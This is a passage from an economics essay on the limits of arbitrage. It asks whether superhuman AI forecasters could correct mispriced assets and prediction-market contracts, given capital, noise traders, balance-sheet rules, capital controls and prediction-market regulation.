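Someone who can predict the crowd may not want to bet against it. In a passage that De Long and colleagues quote, John Maynard Keynes argued in 1936 that long-term investors run greater risks than people who try to "guess better than the crowd how the crowd will behave."

Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $150. A superhuman forecaster knows this, and knows there is a 70% chance that excited buyers will push the price to $180 within three months and a 30% chance that it will fall to $100. The expected price is $156, so buying the share earns $6 on average and shorting it loses $6. The forecaster therefore buys, which pushes the price further from the share's value.

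Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) why competition between informed traders might not quickly correct a price that is too high. In their model, traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many others have already found out. No single trader has enough money to bring the price down, so it falls only when enough of them sell. Each one therefore prefers to hold on for a while and tries to sell just before the rest.

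Hedge funds seem to have done something like this around 2000. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the bubble instead of betting against them. The funds also reduced their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, and so avoided much of the crash. Many of them seem to have known that prices were too high. This is only one episode, but it counts against Friedman's view, since the funds made money by buying overpriced shares and selling them at even higher prices.

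Better forecasting could also end bubbles earlier. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a bubble lasts because traders don't know what the others know. If an AI forecaster's valuation were published to everybody at once, no trader could count on the others to keep holding the asset, and the price might fall that day. Private valuations would not have this effect, and the forecaster's owner would probably earn more by keeping them private until after selling.

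Traders with plenty of money can be tempted in a different way. Makarov (2020), in *Outsized Arbitrage*, models a manager who knows an asset's value, can spend without limit, and cares about the results that clients see along the way. The manager's own purchases raise the price, which makes the existing holdings look better. Under the best strategy for this manager, it pays to keep buying as long as

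$$P < V + \lambda\varphi X$$

Here $P$ is the price, $X$ is the number of contracts the manager already holds, $\lambda$ is the price impact per contract, as in Kyle's model, and $\varphi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when interim results matter more. If 1,000 contracts move the price by one cent, $\varphi$ is 0.5 and the manager holds 20,000 contracts, the manager will keep buying until the price is ten cents *above* the value, even though the manager first bought because the asset was underpriced.

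Makarov thinks this fits the "London Whale," a trader at the bank JPMorgan Chase whose positions in credit derivatives grew to more than $150 billion between January 2011 and March 2012. Other traders saw that prices were wrong and bet against the bank, but they couldn't move prices back. Some eventually told journalists about the position. The bank had to wind it down and lost $6.2 billion. Makarov's account doesn't prove that the trader had the motive in the model, but it shows that traders who see a mispricing may have to wait a long time when a bigger trader is on the other side.

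### Contracts without margin calls

Buyers of the EU contract avoid most of these dangers because they pay in full up front. Even if the price drops to 10 cents, the exchange still holds enough collateral to pay the winners, so it has no reason to ask buyers for more money or to close their positions early as the crypto exchanges did.

Traders who use their own money and can wait until the end of 2029 therefore face no noise-trader risk, although they give up interest and the country may not join. They may even benefit from noise, because if they have spare cash they can buy more contracts at 20 cents than at 40, and if their forecast is correct, each contract is worth the same whichever price they paid.

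A fund that trades with other people's money can still be forced out. Suppose it spends $4,000 on 10,000 contracts at 40 cents, and the price falls to 20. The clients see that they have lost half their money and ask for $1,000 back. The fund has to sell 5,000 contracts at 20 cents, or more contracts at a lower price if the market is thin. At the best forecast of 50 cents each, those 5,000 contracts are worth $2,500, so the clients give up $1,500 in expected value, and the sale makes the price even less accurate.

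Traders on prediction markets can bet that a mispricing will grow, too. A forecaster who thinks the EU contract is worth 50 cents might buy it at 60 before a summit, expecting hopeful headlines to raise the price to 70. But this gets harder as resolution approaches, because the price has to end at zero or a dollar on a date everyone knows. The forecaster has years to sell the 2029 contract to someone more hopeful, but would have only a few hours if it resolved tomorrow.

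## Could AI forecasters earn or attract enough capital to set prices?

A trader with $4,000 can't hold a price in place against people who have $4 million to bet on the other side, however good the trader's forecast is. To set prices, AI forecasters need a large share of the money in a market. They can win that money from worse forecasters or persuade its owners to invest with them.

### Winning the money

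Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how money moves between traders who all choose their stakes by Kelly's rule. The traders ignore their own effect on the price, and an auctioneer matches their bets without taking a cut. The price at which the bets balance is

$$p = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is a trader's forecast and $w_i$ is that trader's share of all the money. In other words, the price is the average forecast, weighted by wealth. If an AI forecaster with 1% of the money says 55% and everyone else says 50%, the price is 50.05 cents.

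When the contract resolves, each trader's share of the money is multiplied by $f_i/p$ if the event happened and by $(1-f_i)/(1-p)$ if it didn't. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities based on new evidence, with shares of money in place of probabilities. In one simulation, a hundred bettors with random, fixed opinions bet 150 times on an event with a 50% chance. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far, because money kept moving to the bettors whose opinions fitted the results.

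Suppose the AI is right and the chance really is 55%. Compared with everyone else's money, the AI's money grows by 10% when the event happens (0.55/0.50) and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't. The logarithm of the ratio between the two rises on average by

$$0.55\ln 1.1 + 0.45\ln 0.9 \approx 0.005$$

per bet. The others start with 99 times as much money, and the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the AI needs about 917 independent bets to hold half of the money. The price of a new contract of this kind would then be 52.5 cents, which is still 2.5 cents too low. To bring the price to 54.5 cents, the AI needs 90% of the money and about 1,360 bets.

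This is only an average. About a third of the time, the AI would have either less than 5% or more than 95% of the money after 917 bets. About 6% of the time, it would have a smaller share than it started with.

The table shows how many bets the AI needs to reach half of the money when everyone else says 50%.

| AI's starting share | Real chance 60% | Real chance 55% | Real chance 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
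| 1% | 228 | 917 | 5,740 |
| 0.1% | 343 | 1,379 | 8,630 |
| One millionth | 686 | 2,760 | 17,300 |

Starting with a ten-thousand-times smaller share of the market's capital only triples the number of bets a forecaster needs to gain substantial influence over prices. The size of other traders' errors matters much more. If prices are already within two cents of the best forecast, even a perfect forecaster needs thousands of bets to gain that influence.

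Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong prices can stay. They measure a forecast's error by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The AI's final share of the money is its starting share multiplied by $e^{L-L_{AI}}$, where $L$ is the total log loss of the prices and $L_{AI}$ is that of the AI's forecasts. Its share can't exceed 100%, so if it starts with 1%, its total log loss can be at most 4.6 lower than the market's, however many contracts there are and however they turn out. Spread evenly over 10,000 contracts near 50 cents, that difference corresponds to a mispricing of about 1.5 cents on each.

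### When the best forecaster doesn't get rich

The calculation assumes that the bets are independent and made one at a time. If the contracts come in groups of ten that depend on the same election, the AI might need more than 9,000 of them instead of 917.

It also leaves out how long money stays locked up. Under Kelly's rule, the AI's first stake is about a tenth of its money, so it can have only about ten bets open at once. The stakes shrink as the AI gets richer and the price improves, but 917 bets still take about 80 rounds. That is a year and a half if the contracts resolve in a week, and about 240 years if they resolve in three years, like the EU contract, unless prices reach the forecast sooner and the AI can sell.

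The AI's share of capital also depends on how fast the other traders add money. The AI gains only 0.5% per bet on them, so its share stops growing if deposits raise their total by 0.5% per bet. With ten independent bets a month, that takes deposits of about 5% a month. With a hundred, it takes about 65% a month, which no exchange could keep up for long. So noise traders with salaries can keep their mistakes in prices much more easily on questions that resolve slowly than on those that resolve quickly.

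Spending reduces a trader's capital just as losses do. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, only beliefs and patience determine whose wealth lasts. An accurate trader who spends winnings too quickly can disappear while a less accurate but thriftier one survives. An AI fund that paid out an extra 0.5% of its money per bet would grow no faster than the traders in the example.

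Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody sells a contract on whether a particular person will still have a job in 2040. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets accurate traders may not win in the end, because tastes, such as attitudes to risk, can also affect who survives. Someone who is wrongly optimistic about the only investment on sale may save more to buy it, and end up richer than a better forecaster who saves less. This is a serious gap in Friedman's argument that bad speculators go broke, though it doesn't mean bad forecasters usually win.

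Cautious betting also reduces the AI's influence. Many bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount to protect against mistakes in their forecasts, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that their money then has only that fraction of its usual weight in the price. If an AI has half of the money and bets a quarter of the Kelly amount while everyone else bets the full amount, the price is 51 cents instead of 52.5. Poor betting does more damage, because a good forecaster who doesn't follow Kelly's rule can lose money to a Kelly bettor with worse forecasts, and the price becomes less accurate as the money moves.

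Capital can still grow quickly on a small exchange, as it apparently did for the trader who turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi. In bigger markets, AI forecasters will probably need other people's money to set prices.

### How long it takes to prove skill

Investors often judge a fund by its *Sharpe ratio*. This is the fund's average yearly return above what cash earns, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns, which measures how much they vary. A fund that beats cash by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

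To see whether luck could explain the record, one can calculate the *t-statistic*:

$$t = \text{Sharpe ratio}\times\sqrt{\text{years}}$$

The t-statistic of a fund's returns is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years it has traded. The usual standard of proof for skill is a t-statistic of 2, which a fund without skill has only about a 2% chance of reaching. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it, and a fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. The AI agent that traded a $200 account on Kalshi had a ratio of 3.35, so it would need just over four months if it maintained that ratio. But the trial ran for 26 days, which gives a t-statistic of only about 0.9.

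AI forecasters may prove their skill sooner than people because they can make more bets. A trader who pays 50 cents for contracts worth 55 needs about 400 independent bets to reach a t-statistic of 2. A person who finds two such bets a week takes nearly four years, while a system that finds ten a day takes 40 days.

However, if a thousand people with no skill started AI funds, about 23 of them would reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck. Investors choosing among that many funds should require a higher t-statistic, and a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs nine years to reach 3. A fund's track record is also weaker evidence once the fund has replaced its model, and AI companies release new models every few months.

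The need to look skilled can make a manager trade worse. *Hedge funds, signaling, and optimal lockups* (Linnainmaa and Moreira, 2018) models a skilled manager who can make a long-term trade that loses a little money in normal times and pays off in a rare crash. Clients see the returns but not the positions, so the trade makes the manager look unskilled in a year without a crash. The manager therefore invests less in it. Clients expect skilled managers to cut back in this way, so they take a poor year as even stronger evidence of incompetence, which gives managers still more reason to chase quick profits.

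Linnainmaa and Moreira chose the model's numbers to match data on hedge funds. In the model, the average manager of a new fund gave up 1.46 percentage points of expected return a year, and those who survived the first year still gave up 0.80. An AI fund in the same position would prefer contracts that resolve next week and might not trade the EU contract, even if it was the most mispriced.

Those losses remain even when funds use *lockups*, periods in which clients can't withdraw their money. A lockup lets a manager wait for a slow trade, but it can also leave clients stuck with a bad manager. If the manager turns out to be good, new money arrives and dilutes the early clients' stake, so the lockup mostly matters when the manager is bad. Clients want compensation for that risk, which makes long lockups expensive.

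Hedge funds seem better able to hold trades through losses when clients can't withdraw easily. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, compared hedge funds in two databases. Funds with stricter withdrawal terms recovered faster after a bad year and had more volatile returns, as one would expect if they kept their trades while others had to sell. If the faster recovery only reflected better managers being able to demand stricter terms, those funds should also do better after good years, but Hombert and Thesmar found no difference there. A typical lockup keeps clients' money in a fund for about a year, which is long enough for a mispricing that corrects within months but not for a contract that resolves in 2029.

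### Why the best ideas can be short of money

A manager could try to save time by showing investors the trade itself. Shleifer and Vishny thought this wouldn't work because most people with money don't understand the trades, a problem they called the separation of brains and capital. But some banks have plenty of capital and understand the trades well.

Kondo and Papanikolaou argue in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage* that a bank that can judge a trader's idea can also steal it, because nobody can patent a mispricing and courts can't properly evaluate what the trader told the bank. In their model, banks don't steal ordinary ideas because traders would refuse to deal with them again, but this isn't enough to protect the best ideas.

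The model has two assets with the same payoff and different prices. Noise traders create a gap of $\lambda\xi$ between the prices, where $\xi$ is the imbalance in their orders and $\lambda$ is the price impact per contract. A trader with enough money who buys $X$ of the cheap asset and sells $X$ of the expensive one narrows the gap to $\lambda(\xi-2X)$. The most profitable choice is $X=\xi/4$, which halves the gap and earns $\lambda\xi^2/8$, so tripling the imbalance triples the initial gap and multiplies the profit by nine.

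Suppose a typical idea is worth $1 million, and a bank that stole one would lose $5 million of future business. The trader can safely show the bank a typical idea. But an idea with a gap three times as wide is worth $9 million, so the bank would steal it. The trader knows this, keeps quiet and takes a smaller position. As a result, it is the largest mispricings that get too little money.

Traders may hide ideas from each other for a similar reason. In *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage* (Makarov and Plantin, 2012), traders together have enough money to take every opportunity, but a trader who explains one position also reveals how to find others like it, and so creates a competitor. They keep quiet when opportunities take a medium length of time to pay off. The range of payoff times that leads to secrecy widens when opportunities are easier to find, and a good AI forecaster would make them easier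 to find. One-off ideas are safer to share, so a trader may buy first and then recommend the trade, letting imitators move the price the rest of the way.

AI forecasters could reduce this problem, because the owner of one can reveal a forecast without revealing the system that made it. A bank that hears "50%" can make that trade without the trader, but it would need another forecast for the next one. If any bank can buy equally good forecasts for $8 each, it doesn't need the trader, and the owners of capital could correct prices themselves. They would still have to decide which systems to trust, probably by comparing track records.

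### A gap that needs no forecast

Some mispricings persist even though large banks can see them and have the money to trade on them. Under *covered interest parity*, a dollar should earn the same interest whether its owner lends it directly or converts it to another currency, lends that, and converts the proceeds back at an exchange rate fixed in advance.

Suppose a dollar buys 150 yen today, and a safe one-year loan pays 4% in dollars and 1% in yen. An investor who lends $1 million gets back $1.04 million. Alternatively, the investor can change the money into 150 million yen, lend that, and get back 151.5 million yen. To avoid betting on the exchange rate, the investor signs a *forward contract* today, which sets the rate for changing the yen back in a year. The two choices pay the same if that rate is

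$$150\times\frac{1.01}{1.04}\approx 145.67 \text{ yen per dollar}$$

If banks offer 145.25 instead, the 151.5 million yen convert to about $1.043 million. A trader who can borrow $1 million at 4% can lend it through yen and keep about $3,000, or 30 basis points. The trader knows every price on the first day, so a better forecast of the exchange rate doesn't help.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, such gaps were close to zero. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan found in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* that they averaged 24 basis points for three-month contracts and 27 for five-year ones across ten major currencies between 2010 and 2016. After trading costs, the profit was still 10 to 20 basis points a year. Default risk doesn't explain the gap, because it also appeared when lenders held full collateral. Low trading volume doesn't explain it either, because traders exchanged about $3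 trillion a day in this market.

A better explanation is that the trade takes up room on a bank's balance sheet. Since the crisis, regulators have limited banks' borrowing with a *leverage ratio*, which requires capital (roughly, shareholders' money) in proportion to total assets, however safe those assets are. If the ratio is 3%, a bank needs $30,000 of capital for the million-dollar trade. If its shareholders want 10% a year on that, the trade has to earn $3,000, which is the whole profit in the example. Banks would then have no reason to narrow the gap further. A hedge fund doesn't have to meet the ratio, but it normally borrows its dollars from a bank that does.

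The timing of the gaps supports this. Du and colleagues found that the gap on one-month contracts jumped exactly one month before the end of the quarter, and the gap on one-week contracts jumped one week before. From those dates, new contracts would still be open at quarter-end, when banks report their balance sheets. Three-month contracts, which appear in a report whenever they start, showed no such pattern. Cenedese, Della Corte and Wang found in *Currency Mispricing and Dealer Balance Sheets* that, in the UK, dealers affected by a new leverage rule began to charge about 20 basis points a year more.

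Moskowitz, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Quantities and Covered-Interest Parity*, used confidential data on banks' positions and found that the gaps depend on how scarce safe foreign assets are, how concentrated customers' demand is and how much market power specialized banks have, as well as on the rules banks face. None of these is a forecasting problem.

The customers mostly want protection from changes in the exchange rate. A Japanese insurer that owns American bonds, for example, may sell dollars forward in case the dollar falls, which pushes the forward rate below 145.67 yen. *The Implications of CIP Deviations for International Capital Flows* (Kubitza, Sigaux and Vandeweyer, 2026) finds that euro-area pension funds hedge 76% of their dollar investments on average. Some investors' mandates require them to hedge even when it gets more expensive. They are noise traders in the sense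 that they don't trade on a forecast, but they are not making a mistake.

Demand for hedges rose after the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025. On April 9, Japanese investors paid a premium of 35 basis points to hedge dollars for three months, and at the start of 2026 they still paid 15 to 20 basis points, according to Le and El Dahaby (2026), in *Are foreign investors more cautious over the US dollar?*. The gap in covered interest parity persists, although Borner and Sorg (2026), in *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, found that its jumps at the end of each quarter have weakened since 2022, at least for the Swiss franc.

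Much of the gap is predictable. Shin (2026), in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, studied a version that compares government bonds, using data from 2008 to June 2025. An index of US financial conditions, the strength of the dollar, and the difference between ten-year and two-year US interest rates together explained about 64% of the gap's movements. They still explained half when Shin left out each year in turn and predicted it from the others. Shin warns that a measured gap isn't always a riskless profit, but the gap persisted even though all three figures were public throughout those years.

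Changes in the rules might do more. US regulators have eased the leverage requirement for the largest banks, although BNP Paribas expects the banks' capacity to absorb government debt to remain limited (*United States*, 2026). Forward contracts also use up capital, and *Tensions rise over FX forwards pricing* (Parsons, 2026) reported on December 3 that these costs were a heavy burden on dealers.

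An AI fund that had already made enough money in other markets could avoid part of the problem by lending its own dollars through yen instead of borrowed ones. It would need a bank only for the forward contract, and it would earn 4.3% instead of 4%. But a fund that can earn 20% a year from its forecasts in other markets would make more by investing its money there.

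## What happens to prices when the law keeps traders out?

Bank regulators make the covered-interest trade expensive but don't forbid it. In other markets, the law forbids a trade or allows only certain people to make it, and prices can then stay far apart even though everyone can see the gap.

Suppose a bitcoin sells for $P_A$ in one country and for more, $P_B$, in another, with both prices in dollars. A trader can buy it in the first country and sell it in the second, but then has to bring the money home. If doing so costs a fraction $c$ of the proceeds, the trade pays only when

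$$P_B(1-c) > P_A$$

The premium can therefore grow to $c/(1-c)$ before anyone earns a profit by narrowing it. If getting the money out costs 5%, the premium can reach 5.3%, and if it costs 20%, the premium can reach 25%. If nobody can get the money out, arbitrage sets no upper limit. The formula doesn't include a forecast because the trader can see both prices.

### Bitcoin in South Korea

Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar measured such a gap in *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2020). From December 2017 to early February 2018, bitcoin cost on average over 15% more in South Korea than in the United States, and for several days it cost about 40% more. By the formula, a trader who sold at a 40% premium would break even after losing 29% of the money in getting it out of South Korea.

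The obstacle was South Korea's *capital controls*, rules that limit how much money people can move across the border. A resident could send $50,000 a year abroad without supporting documents. At a 15% premium, a Korean could use that allowance to buy $50,000 of bitcoin abroad, sell it at home for $57,500 and keep $7,500, but only once a year. A thousand people doing this would sell $57.5 million of bitcoin in a year, while Korean exchanges traded billions of dollars of cryptocurrency a day.

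Makarov and Schoar have good evidence that the obstacle was moving money between countries, not moving bitcoin. When they compared the price of one cryptocurrency in terms of another, the gaps between countries were much smaller. Traders could send coins anywhere, so prices were closer when a trade involved no won.

Better forecasting could still shrink the premium by changing how Koreans trade. Someone who buys at a 15% premium loses 13% if the premium disappears, even if the dollar price of bitcoin doesn't move. If an AI forecaster convinced Korean buyers that this would happen within weeks, many would wait, and some owners would sell. But a buyer who expected bitcoin to double, and had no legal way to buy it more cheaply, could sensibly pay the 15%. The premium has disappeared and returned since then, and in March 2024 it was about 10%.

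### One company, two share prices

Many Chinese companies list shares both on the mainland and in Hong Kong. The two kinds carry the same dividends and votes, but an owner can't convert one into the other. Hang Seng Indexes publishes an index of the price gap between them, on which 100 means equal prices. The index was above 150 in early 2024, so mainland shares cost over 50% more on average. By the middle of 2025 it had fallen below 130.

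In November 2014 the authorities opened a link that lets investors on each side buy many of the other side's shares. The index was then near 100, and within a year it had passed 130. Mainland share prices had boomed, and the link let in too little money to keep the two prices together. Mainland individuals need 500,000 yuan in their accounts to use the link, and shares bought through it in Hong Kong can't be sold in Shanghai.

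Even for a trader with accounts in both Shanghai and Hong Kong, betting that a price gap will close is far from riskless. Suppose a share costs 13 yuan in Shanghai and 10 in Hong Kong, and pays a yearly dividend of half a yuan. The Hong Kong buyer earns 5% a year in dividends and the Shanghai buyer 3.8%. An investor who waits for the gap to close earns that extra 1.2 points a year, but there is no date by which the prices must meet. The trader would normally also sell the Shanghai share short, but this has become harder since July 2024, when Chinese regulators suspended a lending scheme that supplied shares to short sellers.

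The law doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups of investors also differ in what else they can buy and how much risk they want. A superhuman forecaster might predict when the gap was likely to narrow, which would make the Hong Kong share a better bet, but the forecast could not make the two shares interchangeable.

### When nobody can bet against a share

Prices can be wrong when short selling is legal but nearly impossible. In March 2000, the share prices of Palm and 3Com implied that the rest of 3Com was worth less than nothing. 3Com still held about 95% of Palm's shares, so only the small remainder was available to borrow. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler reported in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) that short sales of Palm eventually reached 147.6% of the shares in public hands, which is possible because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again.

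Lenders charged as much as 35% a year to lend Palm shares. At that rate, borrowing a share from the day of the listing until 3Com distributed its Palm shares in late July would have cost about $13. Palm was overpriced by at least $41 on the first day, so anyone who could have borrowed shares and held the position until then would have made a large profit after paying the fee. The main difficulty was therefore finding shares to borrow.

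Options traders had the right price for Palm, or close to it. Someone who buys a put option (a right to sell at a set price) and sells the matching call option (a right to buy) has in effect agreed to sell the share later. Lamont and Thaler calculate that in mid-March 2000 this combination sold Palm for about 29% less than the stock market price. The better valuation was already public on another exchange, but the share price did not fall to match it.

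During the financial crisis many governments banned short selling outright. In *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (2013), Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano compared over 16,000 shares in 30 countries. The bans made shares harder to trade, especially those of small companies, and made prices slower to reflect bad news. They didn't hold prices up, except possibly for American financial shares, and the bank rescues the government announced at about the same time could explain that exception.

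South Korea banned short selling on November 6, 2023, after finding that foreign banks had sold shares without borrowing them first. Its main index rose 5.7% that day and fell 2.3% the next. Part of the jump probably came from short sellers buying shares to close their positions, though investors were also hopeful about American interest rates. The ban lasted until March 31, 2025.

A trusted AI forecaster could partly replace short sellers where the law bans them. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when nobody can sell a share short, it goes to the most optimistic investors. Suppose ten investors value a share at $91, $92 and so on up to $100, and there are only enough shares for three of them. The price will be $98, because the seven less optimistic investors can only decline to buy. If all ten adopted the AI's estimate of $95.50, the price would be $95.50 even with the ban in force. This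 only works if the optimists believe the forecast, and Palm's buyers overpaid even though a simple subtraction showed that the price was too high.

### Who may trade on a prediction market?

On Kalshi and Polymarket, pessimists can buy NO, so short selling isn't a problem. Legal access to an account often is.

In January 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, settled charges that Polymarket was running an unregistered exchange. According to The Defiant, the company paid $1.4 million and had to block American users. For the next four years, even the best-informed Americans could not legally bet on the largest crypto prediction market when they thought its prices were wrong.

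In November 2024 FBI agents searched the home of Polymarket's founder, partly to learn whether the company had been illegally letting Americans trade, ABC News reported in *FBI raids Polymarket founder's home*. The government closed that investigation without bringing charges.

The CFTC became friendlier to event contracts after the change of president in 2025. In May 2025 it dropped its appeal in a case over these contracts, and in February 2026 it withdrew a proposal that would have treated more kinds of them as contrary to the public interest, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Polymarket got a CFTC license in January 2026.

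The license covers a separate American exchange. Bloomberg Government reported in *Polymarket Seeks CFTC Blessing to Bring Main Exchange Back to US* (2026) that in April the company was still asking the CFTC to let Americans onto its main exchange. By July it was advertising heavily in the United States. On October 28, Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, relayed a report that an American regulator was investigating whether Polymarket had broken its 2022 promise to keep Americans out.

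Kalshi has had a federal license for years, but states regard its sports contracts as unlicensed gambling. Kalshi and the CFTC say that only federal law applies. One federal appeals court let Kalshi keep its sports contracts in New Jersey, and two others have ruled against the company. New Jersey petitioned the Supreme Court on September 2 to resolve the dispute (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the NFL have urged the justices to take the case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026).

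In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three petitions before the Supreme Court as of November 9.

These disputes affect prices in two ways. Everyone on Kalshi trades in the same order book, so if Utah's residents had to leave, the contracts would have fewer buyers and sellers but still a single price. Polymarket's American and international exchanges are separate, so the same question can have two prices, and only someone with legal access to both can trade one against the other. Kalshi opened to customers from more than 140 countries in October 2025, and a resident of a country that also allows Polymarket can use both.

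Switzerland, Poland, Belgium and Singapore had also restricted Polymarket by early 2025. France's case is the most relevant to efficiency. A French trader known as Théo reportedly made about $85 million by betting on Donald Trump in 2024, after paying for private polls that asked people how their neighbors would vote. Théo was close to an ideal informed trader, with money, patience and information that the price did not reflect. The French gambling regulator began to look into Polymarket, and within weeks the company blocked users in France.

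A regulator can also limit how much each person bets. From 2014 the CFTC's staff tolerated PredictIt, a small political exchange run by a New Zealand university, on condition that it admitted at most 5,000 traders to a contract and let each invest at most $850. At 40 cents, $850 buys 2,125 contracts. If each is worth 50 cents, the trader's expected profit is $212.50, or about $149 after PredictIt's 10% fee on winnings.

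A cap on each trader's stake also stops good forecasters from gaining influence. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' model, money moves to whoever forecasts best until that person sets the price. On PredictIt, a trader with a million dollars in winnings had no more influence on the price than a beginner with $850, so the price worked much like a vote. One superhuman forecaster among 5,000 traders would hardly have moved it. The price would have become accurate only if most of the 5,000 had used such a forecaster. In 2025 the CFTC dropped the limit on the number of traders and raised the $850 limit to $3,500.

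Some contracts may not be available to anyone. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will judge contracts about terrorism, war, gaming and unlawful acts. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication. If the CFTC bars a contract on a war, no licensed exchange will have a price for a forecaster to correct, however accurately it can estimate the chance of that war.

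### Trades that regulators punish

Traders with access to a market can still be punished if the trades they make to correct prices look illegal. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, temporarily barred the American trading firm Jane Street from the country's markets and seized 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) that it called unlawful gains.

SEBI's main example was January 17, 2024, when options on an index of bank shares expired. Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees of the banks' shares and futures in the morning. Meanwhile, it used options to build a position equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees of the index. Later it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. The firm lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made over 7 billion on the options. SEBI argued that the morning purchases had held the index up so that Jane Street could bet against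 it at better prices.

Jane Street called this "basic index arbitrage trading". Options on an index imply a price for the index. When that price is higher than the price of the underlying shares, an arbitrageur sells the index through options and buys the shares. By the firm's account, its purchases brought two prices for the same thing closer together, as arbitrage is supposed to do.

This explains the direction of the trades better than their size. Arbitrageurs normally buy about as much as they sell, and the share and futures purchases could offset at most 14% of the option position. The rest was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal, but SEBI objected to Jane Street placing it while buying enough shares to support the index. Jane Street handed over the money, which let it trade again, and appealed to a tribunal in September 2025.

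Any trader whose orders move prices faces some version of this problem, and an AI forecaster that finds thousands of linked mispricings would face it often. Its owner might have to show a regulator that each purchase was based on an earlier forecast. AI systems can log each forecast and when they made it, so this may be easier for them than for people. A cautious firm might still skip the larger trades.

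Insider-trading rules keep out some of the people who know most. In August, the trade journalist Antonina Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, described a soldier whom prosecutors accuse of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Those figures imply that the soldier paid at most about eight cents per contract on average. The purchases would have pushed the price toward the truth, but the law forbids such trades.

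The CFTC's enforcement staff published an advisory on the subject in February, after an exchange disciplined two of its traders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates shares, is also watching, partly because people can now bet on company earnings (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*).

These rules probably help AI forecasters. In Kyle's model, market makers move prices further when they expect to be trading against an insider, which costs every other informed trader money. An AI forecaster may also be able to work out legally what an insider knows, since analysts are free to piece together public clues about something a company hasn't announced. But the rules do apply to a bank whose AI system has read a client's merger plans, so if the same system also trades for the bank, the bank needs to keep the two jobs separate.

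### Can an AI agent place the order?

An AI system can't open a brokerage account in its own name, so it trades through a person's or a company's. Brokers have started to make this easy. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' AI agents in May 2026, and in September the investing app Public added contracts from Kalshi.

In Public's version, a customer describes a strategy and the AI turns it into fixed rules, such as buying when the odds reach a certain level (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The customer has to approve the rules, which then run as ordinary code, and the agent can't trade outside them.

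The agent that Gu and colleagues gave $200 chose its own trades, so under Public's rules a customer would have had to keep approving changes. But it traded on Kalshi, so this limit mostly affects ordinary customers who rely on a broker's app. Shleifer and Vishny considered and rejected the idea of a market in which millions of these small traders correct prices.

### Would evasion or lobbying remove the barriers?

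When a rule causes a gap between prices, people can profit by getting around the rule. In 2022, Korean regulators found over $7 billion of suspicious transfers abroad, much of it money from crypto exchanges disguised as payments for imports. Evasion on that scale must have narrowed the premium. But the risk of getting caught is part of the cost $c$. If smugglers expect to lose everything one time in ten, $c$ is at least 10%, and they have no reason to act until the premium passes 11%.

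Americans can use Polymarket's main exchange by running software that disguises their location. That may be enough for somebody with a few thousand dollars, but a hedge fund with auditors can't do it. So evasion mostly brings in small traders, and the largest mispricings are left to people who have both money and legal permission to trade. Hiding will also get harder on licensed exchanges, because a new CFTC rule will make them collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

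Companies have had more success by getting the rules changed. Donald Trump Jr. advises Kalshi, and his investment firm has put money into Polymarket. In October the CFTC proposed to write event contracts into the definition of the products it regulates, which would strengthen its claim that states can't regulate them. The industry's opponents lobby too. States tax the sportsbooks they license, and those sportsbooks lose business to Kalshi. Traders who already have permission to profit from a price gap may also defend the legal barrier that causes it, because they earn more while others are kept out.

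Better AI would give both sides more to gain or lose, though perhaps not much more. Sports bring in billions, but a forecaster who could make $65 on a thin contract won't pay for lobbying.

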